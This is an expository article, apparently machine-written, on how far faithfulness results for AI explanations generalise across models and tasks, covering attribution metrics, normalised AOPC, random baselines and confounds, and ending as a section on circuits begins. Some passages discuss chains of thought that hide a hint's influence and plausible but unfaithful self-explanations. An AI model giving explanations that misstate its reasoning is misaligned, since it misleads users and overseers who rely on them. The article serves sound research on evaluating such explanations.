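# When faithfulness results about AI explanations generalise across models and tasks

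## What a faithfulness result claims, and about which models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers train it on very large amounts of text, but they don't design the steps it uses to reach an answer. Those steps are determined by the weights the network learns in training. Interpretability is the research field that tries to work out those steps. Its explanations range from a few highlighted words in a prompt to a wiring diagram of part of the network. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly describes what produced the output.

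Testing for faithfulness is laborious, so most studies use a few models and a few sets of prompts, but their conclusions are often about language models in general. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of research on the inner mechanisms of networks had covered only convolutional image networks, BERT-like text models and GPT-like text models. They call it a somewhat open question how far the findings carry over to other models. How far a faithfulness result generalises depends on which kind of explanation the study tested, how it measured faithfulness, what it varied, and exactly what it concluded.

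### Four forms of explanation

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, illustrates several forms of explanation with one item from FEVER, a public collection of claims to check against written evidence. The claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. The evidence mentions the riots and Los Angeles County, California, and the model has to decide whether this evidence supports the claim.

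An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Here the highest scores might go to "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Some methods delete or mask each word in turn and record how much the output changes. Others calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the word. Single-word scores cannot show relations between words, such as that "Rodney" in the claim matters because the same name occurs in the evidence. Some methods therefore score pairs of words or phrases.

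A circuit is a small subset of a network's components and connections that, according to a researcher, carries out a given behaviour. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. It uses two attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. The first marks each word with the identity of the word before it, so in a story that mentions "Mrs Ploverdale", it marks "Ploverdale" as preceded by "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the second head finds the word with that mark and raises the probability that "Ploverdale" comes next. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, regards the second kind of head as a particularly promising candidate for a component that recurs across models.

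A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. In the riots example, it might be "The evidence places the riots in Los Angeles County. No county in the USA has more inhabitants. Therefore, the evidence supports the claim." This text is part of the model's input when it produces the answer, so it can influence the answer but does not necessarily do so.

A self-explanation is a model's own statement, in words, of why it gave an answer. A user who asks the model why it answered "supported" might read that the riots happened in Los Angeles County, which is the most populous in the country. The wording could be almost the same as in the chain of thought. But in the usual arrangement the answer already exists when the model writes the explanation, and the explanation cannot have produced it. (Some systems generate the explanation first, or the two together, as Sun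 notes, and then the line between the two forms blurs.)

### Faithful and plausible

The commonly used definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. If a model answered "supported" only because the claim names a famous event, an explanation that reported this would be faithful, but most readers would find it unconvincing. They would find a fluent explanation about county populations more convincing, even though it would be unfaithful.

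Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do serious harm. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. Here, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

They also show why good results with users are not evidence of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, yet the highlights would not reflect how the model decided. Human ratings of an explanation therefore measure only its plausibility. Comparing it with explanations that people wrote in advance also measures only plausibility, because those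 describe what a model ought to have done, and a faithful method must also explain wrong answers.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong about some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect any method to fail a strict yes-or-no standard, and they consider it unproductive to keep producing counterexamples. They propose instead to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input. A method might work well for judging the sentiment of film reviews but badly for answering questions. On this view, a claim that a method is faithful is incomplete unless it specifies the model, the task or inputs, and the degree of faithfulness.

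### Why every measurement uses a stand-in

Researchers cannot compare an explanation directly with the model's true reasoning, because they do not have access to that reasoning. They instead test something that should be true if the explanation is faithful, usually by changing one thing and observing the output.

For attributions the change is erasure. Suppose a model gives "supported" a probability of 0.90. The researcher deletes the words with the highest scores and the probability falls to 0.50; the drop of 0.40 is called comprehensiveness, and a large drop suggests that the model needed those words. Then the researcher keeps only those words and deletes the rest. If the probability stays near 0.90, the words were also sufficient. (The numbers are invented.)

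For circuits, the researcher switches components off (ablation) or overwrites their activity with activity recorded on a different prompt (activation patching). For a chain of thought, two common tests measure reliance and hint acknowledgement. To measure the model's reliance on its written reasoning, the researcher alters or removes the reasoning and records the extent to which the answer changes. To measure hint acknowledgement, the researcher plants a hint in the prompt, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B, and checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint's influence when the answer moves to B. For self-explanations, the researcher can insert a word into the input and, when this flips the answer, check whether the explanation mentions that word.

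Each of these tests depends on an assumption that can fail. Deleting words leaves unnatural text, which may itself change the output. A chain of thought may leave out a hint because the model ran out of room to write. Sun reports the objection that the inserted-word test measures only whether a model's outputs agree with one another, not whether the same internal computation produced them. A newer test for chains of thought makes the model unlearn the knowledge in one reasoning step and measures whether the answer changes, but unlearning irrelevant or shuffled content can also change the score substantially.

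To check whether faithfulness tests for chains of thought agree with one another, Sun and co-workers trained models to score better on one test and then applied the others. Gains on one test that edits the text did not consistently appear on other tests of the same kind. They conclude that the tests capture distinct facets of faithfulness. This is good reason to name the test with every faithfulness score, and to be wary of apparent contradictions between papers that use different tests.

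A test must also be one the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a condition for any check, drawing on an older finding that some methods produce the same output even after the model's weights are randomised. Such a method reveals nothing about the model, however sensible its output looks.

People often conclude more from an intervention than it supports, even when it is well run. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If activity in one layer predicts refusals, a researcher can conclude that the layer contains information about refusal. If overwriting that activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that intervening on that layer changes refusal under the conditions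 tested. The experiment does not show that the layer is the only route to refusal, because another pathway might produce refusals just as well. It also does not show that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts written to get around refusals.

### What a study samples

A faithfulness study takes a selection from at least six things:

- prompts, meaning the individual inputs and the wording around them;
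- tasks, such as fact-checking or arithmetic;
- models;
- training seeds, the random numbers that set a network's starting weights, so that two runs of one recipe end in two different networks;
- model families, each a set of models of different sizes from one developer that share an architecture and a training recipe;
- the measuring method, down to details such as whether the researcher deletes a word or masks it.

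A result can be secure along one of these and untested along another. Trott demonstrates this unusually clearly with Pythia, a family of models released for research. He took nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable weights of the network), and looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding word. They appeared at nearly the same point in training in every model, after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size, and at 0.95 between models of different sizes.

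The position of the heads was less consistent than the time at which they formed. In the smallest models they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and agreement across sizes was low. Someone who had examined a single run could have reported both the time and the position with equal confidence, but only the time would have generalised to other runs. The finding about time is also limited, because all the models belong to one family and Trott measured where the heads attend without testing what they contribute to the output.

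A faithfulness result can also fail to generalise across inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports on 270 small models trained to classify strings of brackets, far more models than in almost any other interpretability study. When the researchers ablated components, the effect on familiar inputs was only weakly correlated with the effect on inputs unlike those in training, so the large number of models did not make up for a narrow range of inputs.

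The name of a commercial model can refer to different networks at different times, as Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*. They cite a test of whether numbers are prime, on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% when OpenAI replaced its March 2023 releases with those of June. A study of such a model tests one version on one date, and nobody can repeat it once the company withdraws that version.

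### Five kinds of claim

"Written reasoning is faithful on arithmetic word problems" is an invented example of a faithfulness claim. If a researcher tests it by changing one number in a model's chain of thought, and calls the reasoning faithful when the answer changes to match on at least 80% of problems, the claim can still mean five things.

| Kind of claim | The sentence in that form | What it needs |
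|---|---|---|
| Existence | At least one language model writes faithful reasoning on arithmetic word problems. | One model that passes a test it could have failed. |
| Universal | Every language model writes faithful reasoning on arithmetic word problems. | An argument that covers untested models; one model that fails refutes it. |
| Average over a population | Across openly released language models, the answer follows the changed number in 85% of arithmetic word problems on average. | A defined population, a sample that represents it, and an estimate of how much its members differ. |
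| Comparison | Model A's reasoning is more faithful than Model B's on arithmetic word problems. | The same prompts and test for both, fixed versions of both, and a difference too large for chance. |
| Cause | Making a language model larger makes its reasoning on arithmetic word problems less faithful. | Models that differ in size while everything else that matters stays the same, or an analysis that removes the rest. |

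Existence claims are easy to support and often valuable. Michaelov and colleagues accept even a closed commercial system as evidence for one, though they reject such systems for most other purposes. If a product that millions of people use writes misleading explanations, that is worth knowing even if other products don't.

Universal claims are hard to establish because no sample of models is complete. They also need a threshold like the 80% above, because under a strict standard the argument about lost information rules them out before any testing. One serious universal conjecture is the universality hypothesis, which holds that different neural networks learn similar features and circuits. Sharkey and colleagues argue that comparing results across several types of model could support or refute it, and that studying only transformers (the architecture behind BERT and GPT) cannot show what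 is peculiar to them.

A claim about the average across models looks more modest, but it is hard to support because there is no complete list of language models to sample from, as pollsters sample from an electoral roll. Trott observes that the models available to researchers exist because of particular research or commercial interests, and so do not represent the models that could exist. A study can instead cover a population it can list, such as all openly released models above a certain size. However, many of those are closely related, and ten models from one family provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

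Commercial chat systems are hard to compare because each may add hidden instructions to every prompt, filter the output, search the web or call other software. When two such systems differ, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the difference comes from the language models or from these additions. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. If a model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it, researchers can test it on its own and return to the same version later.

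Authors do not always mark which kind of claim they are making. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the causal strength of each claim's wording with that of its evidence, for example whether a paper had shown that a component causes a behaviour or only correlates with it. In about half of the cases, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. This figure is uncertain because language models did the rating, and when seven of them used the same fixed prompt, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%. Agreement on the strength of the wording was moderate, below the level the researchers had set in advance. They add that much of the gap reflects habits of vocabulary and need not mean that the findings are unreliable. They propose a checklist that includes the line "This applies to: (and not beyond)". An author might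 fill in one small model and English subject-verb agreement, which would exclude other languages, larger models and different tasks.

### Confounds, and two ways of handling groups

Causal claims are harder to support when there is a confound, a factor that varies together with the one under study and could produce the same pattern. The standard example for language models is the effect of size. Larger models are usually more accurate at the task and trained on more text, and they have often had different post-training (the training after the initial next-word stage, which teaches a model to follow instructions, among other things). If the larger models in a study give more faithful explanations, any of these differences could be responsible, alone or in combination.

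For example, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used activation patching to measure the faithfulness of self-explanations, and had another language model, GPT-4o, rate their plausibility. Larger models gave better explanations, and models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training, clustered at high plausibility and high faithfulness. The paper suggests that scaling models up and improving their general performance can improve their explanations, but urges caution because the sample was small. Even a larger sample of models would not show whether size, performance or tuning was responsible for the better explanations if all three still rose together.

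The measuring method can also be a confound. To test whether a model has learned English grammar, a researcher can compare the probabilities it assigns to a correct sentence and a slightly altered, incorrect one, or show it both sentences and ask which is grammatical. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that the second method favours larger and more heavily tuned models, because it also tests the ability to answer questions. Any faithfulness test that depends on a model following instructions could favour the same models, in which case an apparent effect of size would be partly due to the test.

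The cleanest solution is to find or train models that differ in only one respect. The Pythia models come close to differing only in size, since they were all trained on the same text, but the larger ones also tend to perform better. Where no such set of models exists, researchers use statistical methods instead.

A fixed effect is a separate constant that the analyst fits for each model or task to remove its average from the comparison. If the analyst fits one for every task, a task on which all models score low no longer makes the models tested on it look worse than the others, but the analysis gives no information about tasks outside the study.

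A random effect treats each model or task as a draw from a larger population and estimates how much results vary across that population. This allows conclusions about untested models or tasks, provided that the tested ones resemble a random sample.

Trott estimated how model size relates to the heads that attend to the preceding word, treating the seed as a random effect. He found that larger models developed these heads earlier and more strongly. His nine seeds provide some evidence that the finding holds for other runs of the Pythia recipe. But all four sizes come from a single family, so his data can't be used to estimate how much the finding would change in another family.

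## Comparing attribution scores between models and tasks

Researchers usually summarise the faithfulness of a set of attributions as one number for each model and task, then compare the numbers. With a standard type of score, the best and worst scores that any explanation could get differ from model to model. So even if both scores are measured correctly, model A's explanations can score 0.6 and model B's 0.4 without model A's being more faithful.

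### The perturbation test

Researchers call the scored parts of an input features. In text they are usually words or tokens, and in images they are pixels. To test an attribution, a researcher ranks the features from the highest score to the lowest and removes them one at a time in that order. After each removal the researcher runs the model again and records how far the output has dropped below its original value. The average of these drops is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

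$$\text{AOPC}(f,x,r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f(x)-f\big(x\setminus\{r_1,\dots,r_i\}\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output on the full input, usually the probability of the answer it chose. $N$ is the number of features, $r$ is the order of removal, and $x\setminus\{r_1,\dots,r_i\}$ is the input without the first $i$ features in that order. The average is high when the output drops early, which suggests that the top-ranked features mattered to the output.

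Comprehensiveness (the drop after deleting a set of words) and sufficiency (the drop after keeping only that set) were originally defined for a single set. AOPC extends both by averaging the drop over sets of every size. Removing features from the highest-ranked down gives comprehensiveness, where a high score is good. Removing them from the lowest-ranked up gives sufficiency, where a low score is good because each step tests whether the remaining, higher-ranked features are enough.

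Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose an input contains words A, B and C, and a model's output is 0.7 if A or B is present, plus 0.3 if C is present. One explanation picks out A and the other picks out C. Keeping only A lowers the output by 0.3 and keeping only C lowers it by 0.7, so A scores better on sufficiency. Deleting A changes nothing, because B is still there, but deleting C lowers the output by 0.3, so C scores better on comprehensiveness. Both measurements are correct, because A comes closer to being enough for the full output and C is needed for part of it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between such tests has to be based on the explanation's purpose, for example what a lender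 claims in a notice giving the main reasons for refusing a loan.

### Why the limits differ between models

Two input features are enough to show the problem with comparing attribution scores between models. In each case below, the output is 1 when both features are present and 0 when both are absent.

| How the output depends on the features | Drop after one removal | Drop after both | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
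| It needs both (AND) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 for every ranking |
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 for every ranking |
| 0.8 × first + 0.2 × second, best ranking | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 × first + 0.2 × second, worst ranking | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A perfect explanation of the third model has a comprehensiveness of 0.9, and the worst possible explanation has 0.6. Any explanation of the AND model scores 1.0, even one that ranks the features at random. Every explanation of the OR model scores below 0.6. A researcher who compared scores across the three models would learn how the models combine features, but nothing about the explanations.

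*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt et al., 2025) identifies two causes of such differences. One is the number of features a model relies on. The paper compares two models that each compute a weighted sum of four features, one with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the other with 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. In an additive model the correct attributions are the weights, so both models can be explained perfectly. The perfect explanation has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second model gets most of its output from one feature.

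The other cause is how features interact. In a further pair of models, the four features form two pairs, one worth 0.7 of the output and the other 0.3. One model needs only one feature from a pair to produce that pair's share of the output, while the other needs both. AOPC can only lie between 0.325 and 0.6 for the first model and between 0.65 and 0.925 for the second, so the ranges do not overlap.

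Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPC scores across models. Some do so to show that a training method makes models more interpretable, but the method could improve the score merely by making a model depend on fewer words. Researchers still use these measures to compare altered networks. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to judge how removing attention layers affects explanations. A network with fewer layers computes a different function, so the highest and lowest scores it can reach may differ from those of the original.

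### Normalising by the best and worst rankings

The remedy that Edin and colleagues propose is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking could get for a particular model and input, and to report where the actual score lies between them:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit}-\text{lower limit}}$$

In the two-feature example, the best ranking for the third model now scores 1 and the worst scores 0. For the AND and OR models, the two limits are equal, so the formula divides by zero and the score is undefined. That is reasonable, since neither feature deserves a higher rank. When the limits are close but not equal, the formula divides by a small number, so a tiny difference in AOPC becomes a large difference in the normalised score.

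Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal. A text of twelve words has about 479 million orders, so the researchers did this only for short texts. For longer ones they used beam search, which builds an order one feature at a time. At each step, the search takes every partial order it has kept, extends it with each remaining feature in turn, and keeps only the few best results, for example five. It runs once for the upper limit and once for the lower. On short texts, beam search produced nearly the same rankings of models and methods as the exhaustive search.

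The study covered twelve models of four architectures (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2), all with between 66 and 124 million parameters. Each model was trained on one of five datasets. Yelp, IMDB and SST-2 contain reviews to classify as positive or negative, AG News contains news items to sort by topic, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences to classify by whether one follows from the other. The rankings came from eight attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit on the score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second.

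Edin and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how much normalising changed the rankings. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when half of the pairs are in the opposite order, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. The results below are for the longer texts.

| Dataset | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness | Ranking of models: sufficiency | Ranking of methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods: sufficiency |
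|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The size of the effect varies. On Yelp, about a quarter of the pairs of models changed order on sufficiency (a correlation of 0.47), but only about one pair in fifteen did on comprehensiveness (0.87). The lowest correlation, 0.25 for AG News, comes from just three models. Normalising had a larger effect on short texts than on long ones. The researchers suspect that most words in a long text do not affect the output, and that averaging over their removal brings the scores and their limits closer together.

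Normalising the scores hardly changed the order of attribution methods within one model. This is partly because, for a single input and model, normalising rescales all the scores by the same amount, so it cannot reverse the order of any two. The order can change only when scores are averaged over many inputs. Someone choosing the best method for one model can therefore usually skip normalising, although Edin and colleagues do not rule out exceptions in other models and tasks.

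Some differences between models remained after normalising. On Yelp, the best attribution method scored 0.75 in normalised comprehensiveness for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. The other methods also did worse on the RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that many methods assume features act independently, and that the RoBERTa model may violate this assumption more than the others, but they did not examine how the model works internally.

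The time needed to compute the limits may explain why raw scores remain common. With BERT on an A100, a powerful graphics processor, a beam of five took about one minute per example for a text of 100 features and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. Models trained on AG News needed a beam of 1,000 for stable results, even though the texts are short. Computing time grows in proportion to model size, so for a model with 8 billion parameters, a thousand 100-feature examples would take roughly 1,200 hours on the same processor. However, the limits only need to be computed once for each model and dataset.

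*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses a correction that needs less computation, dividing comprehensiveness by the model's original output. This helps when one model starts from a probability of 0.9 and another from 0.5. But in the two-feature example every model starts from 1, so the division leaves the gap between the AND and OR models' scores unchanged.

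Another adjustment makes comparisons between attribution methods fairer. Some tests use the scores themselves, not just their order, to decide how much of each word to remove, so two methods may remove different amounts of information in total. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) normalises for the expected loss of information.

### A size effect measured on four models

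Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, compared the raw comprehensiveness of LIME explanations across four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a BERT-like model, from 22 to 304 million parameters. LIME approximates a model's behaviour around one input with a much simpler model and uses the simpler model's weights as attribution scores. Heyen and colleagues explained 100 examples from each of three datasets. The largest model scored highest on all three, which they took as a sign that LIME explanations are more faithful for larger models.

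The strength of this evidence differs between datasets. On CoS-e, a set of commonsense questions with five possible answers, comprehensiveness rose with each increase in model size, from 0.304 to 0.391. If size had no effect, four scores would fall in this order one time in 24. On MNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, the scores from smallest to largest model were 0.785, 0.817, 0.796 and 0.823. The standard errors were between 0.022 and 0.027, so the gap between the smallest and largest models is barely bigger than its uncertainty. The same four models produced the scores on all three datasets, so the results are not three independent confirmations.

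Even the clear rise on CoS-e has several possible explanations. Accuracy also rose with size, from 33% to 38%. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed the probability the model originally gave its answer, so a more confident model can score higher whichever words the researcher removes. Without normalising the scores, researchers cannot tell whether the larger models had more faithful explanations or just a higher limit on their scores.

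Heyen and colleagues also question the measure, because deleting the important words from a "neutral" pair in the two sentence-pair datasets may well leave another neutral pair. Comprehensiveness was generally lower for neutral pairs than for contradictions, so a model's score depends partly on the mix of answers. They also found that agreement between LIME's explanations and human highlights stayed flat as model size and accuracy rose, and inferred a mismatch between the explanations and the models' internal processes. Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction weakens that inference, because agreement with people measures plausibility, and a more accurate model need not use the words that people would pick.

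### Whether the best method stays the best

Attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. A researcher therefore has to choose a method and would like to rely on tests that somebody else ran on a different model.

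Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, checked whether this is safe for image classifiers. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, covers eight attribution methods, six convolutional architectures and four datasets. They tested 13 of the 24 possible pairs of architecture and dataset. For each pair, they removed pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, which gave 26 rankings of the eight methods.

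They called two rankings strongly correlated if Spearman's rank correlation, another measure on which 1 means identical order, was above 0.8. When they kept the dataset and changed the architecture, only 2 of 18 comparisons met this standard. When they kept the architecture and changed the dataset, 5 of 18 did. Guided Backpropagation, for example, did very well on a VGG-19 network trained on ImageNet but came third from last on the same architecture trained on pictures of food. None of the comparisons between the two orders of removal met the standard.

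ROAD, a proposed fix, fills removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their surroundings. It had made the two orders of removal agree in earlier work, but it did not help when Duan and colleagues tried it on four cases involving two architectures and two datasets, where none of the correlations was strong.

Rankings were much more stable within one training run. For a ResNet-18 learning to classify satellite images, the ranking after 200 passes through the training data was almost the same as after 100 or 150, and only slightly different from the ranking after 50. This stability makes it less likely that the disagreements between architectures are random noise in the test. But versions of one network from the same run share their starting weights and most of their training, so their agreement is weak evidence that a second run with a different seed would produce the same ranking.

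Duan and colleagues ranked the methods overall by counting how often each one beat each of the others across the 26 cases and converting the results into scores. Input × Gradient came first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07. If the scores use natural logarithms, this gap means that Input × Gradient wins about 56% of its comparisons with Integrated Gradients. The ranking is therefore little help in choosing between these two for a new network, but it gives good reason to avoid Deconvolution, which came last with −3.97.

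These results are consistent with the stable method rankings in Edin and colleagues' table, which compares raw with normalised scores for the same models, whereas Meta-Rank compares different models. Normalising cannot make a method that works on one network work on another. Meta-Rank includes no transformers and no text, so its figures do not show how often the best method changes between language models. Edin and colleagues' experiments give at least one hint that the best method can change. DecompX, a method designed for transformers, was the best on reviews, but LIME and Integrated Gradients seemed better on SNLI.

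### Comparison with random explanations

A normalised score of 0 means the worst possible ranking, not a random one. In the models with two pairs of features, a random ranking has an average normalised score of 1/3 if either member of a pair is enough and 2/3 if the model needs both. A score of 0.6 would be well above chance for the first kind of model and below chance for the second. To find out whether an attribution contains any information, a researcher has to test random explanations too.

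Some recent evaluations include a random baseline. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, computes AOPC for features in random order as well as in descending and ascending order of importance. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) instead measures how much an explanation helps to predict a Llama model's behaviour. Pointing out the sentence with the highest attribution improved exact-match accuracy by 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence. Pointing out single tokens worked poorly, whether they were chosen by attribution or at random.

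In *ICE*, the broadest comparison of this kind, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using 500 examples per dataset and two attribution methods. One method averages the attention each token receives over all layers and heads. The other uses the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token.

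For each example, the researchers kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and removed the rest. They then measured how much of the model's original confidence remained, relative to its confidence on an empty input. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 0.50 for an empty text. The two words preserve 0.22 of the original 0.28 above the empty level, or 79%. The researchers repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less confidence than the highest-scoring tokens. Since every set leaves equally little text, damage from the removal affects both the random sets and the highest-scoring tokens.

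They also removed text in two ways. Deletion takes the tokens out, while retrieval infill replaces them with tokens from other examples and filters out words that reveal the answer. The table shows win rates for attention, in per cent, with deletion before the slash and infill after it.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
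| LFM2, 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Mistral, 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |

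With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had a win rate below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty call anti-faithful. Four of these used attention and 14 used gradients. Another eight were between 50% and 55%, which they call near-random. In nearly half of the combinations, the attribution did little or no better than choosing words at random. The gradient method often gave its highest score to a function word at the start of the sentence, such as "a" in the film example, and ignored the adjectives.

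The label "anti-faithful" is too strong for some of these cases. Half of the 18 win rates are within five points of 50%, and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for other settings with low win rates extend about five points either way. With 56 settings, a few would also fall below 50% by chance. A faithful attribution can also have a low win rate. If any one of many words would be enough for the answer, as in the OR model, even a perfect explanation has little advantage over random words. Win rates can therefore show whether an attribution beats chance on a given model and task, but they don't reliably show which model has the more faithful explanations.

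The order of the two methods generalised best. With deletion, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The win rates themselves generalised much less. Llama 3.1 had the highest win rate, 97.2% with gradients on e-SNLI (a version of SNLI with human highlights), but only 46.0% with the same method on SST-2. There is also no clear pattern by size. GPT-2, the smallest model, had a win rate above 60% with attention on three of the four tasks, while Llama 3.1, the largest, did so on one. The models also differ in developer and post-training, so this is not a fair test of size.

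Random baselines can also overturn conclusions from raw scores. Basu and Chakraborty evaluated individual steps of written reasoning with both raw scores and random baselines, in 120 combinations of model, task and measure. The two approaches disagreed in 53 combinations, and in 49 of those the raw score indicated faithfulness but the comparison with random steps did not. In one case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of only 19%. Removing almost any part of the text lowered the output, so a large drop was only weak evidence that the part singled out by the explanation was especially important.

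### How removal, wording and language change the result

Changing the removal method moved 5 of the 28 attention results across the 55% line that separates weak evidence of faithfulness from none. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with infill. Qwen's result on the same task stayed at about 77%. On IMDB's long reviews, infill gave four of the seven models a higher win rate than deletion, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very damaged text.

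A smaller experiment was more reassuring. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports on one model with 0.8 billion parameters and 100 examples. Replacing words with a mask token instead of deleting them lowered comprehensiveness, in one case from 0.664 to 0.598, but the better attribution methods kept their lead over random rankings. Masking does not work for every model, though. When Basu and Chakraborty tried it on GPT-2, the win rate of attention on SST-2 fell from about 60% to 13%. They attribute this to degenerate output from a model that had not learned to handle masked text. (Circuit scores also depend on how the researcher switches components off.)

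The wording of the instruction mattered as much as the choice of model. Basu and Chakraborty tested GPT-2 on SST-2 with five prompts, and the win rate of attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%, a spread of 29 points. In the main comparison, the win rates of the seven models, each tested with deletion, spanned 23 points on the same task. A study that tests each model with a single prompt could easily mistake an effect of wording for a difference between models.

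They also tested French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic, using reviews and other opinionated texts. With deletion, attention fell below 50% in 12 of the 41 combinations that gave a valid result, compared with 4 of 28 in English. No model did well in every language. Llama 3.1 had a win rate of 80.8% in French but 39.1% in German, while Qwen reached 82.7% in German but only 50.2% in Hindi. Differences in how finely a model splits each language into tokens do not explain the pattern, since GPT-2 breaks Hindi into far more tokens than English, yet had a win rate of 65.4% in Hindi.

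Some of these figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The preprint's most extreme example is GPT-2 in French, where attention has a win rate of 15.8%. Another table in the preprint lists 49.0% for the same model, language and share of tokens, which would be about chance.

Basu and Chakraborty's datasets contain different material in each language, so they controlled for content by translating 200 English sentences from SST-2 into French and German. GPT-2 had done much better in German than in French on the original datasets (52.4% to 15.8%). On the translated sentences it did slightly better in French (37.6% to 34.1%), so much of the apparent difference between languages came from the datasets.

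## Whether a circuit survives new prompts and analysis choices

Like attribution results, circuit results depend on details of the test, even when the model stays the same. It is worth checking whether another researcher would find the same circuit in the original model before looking for it in other models.

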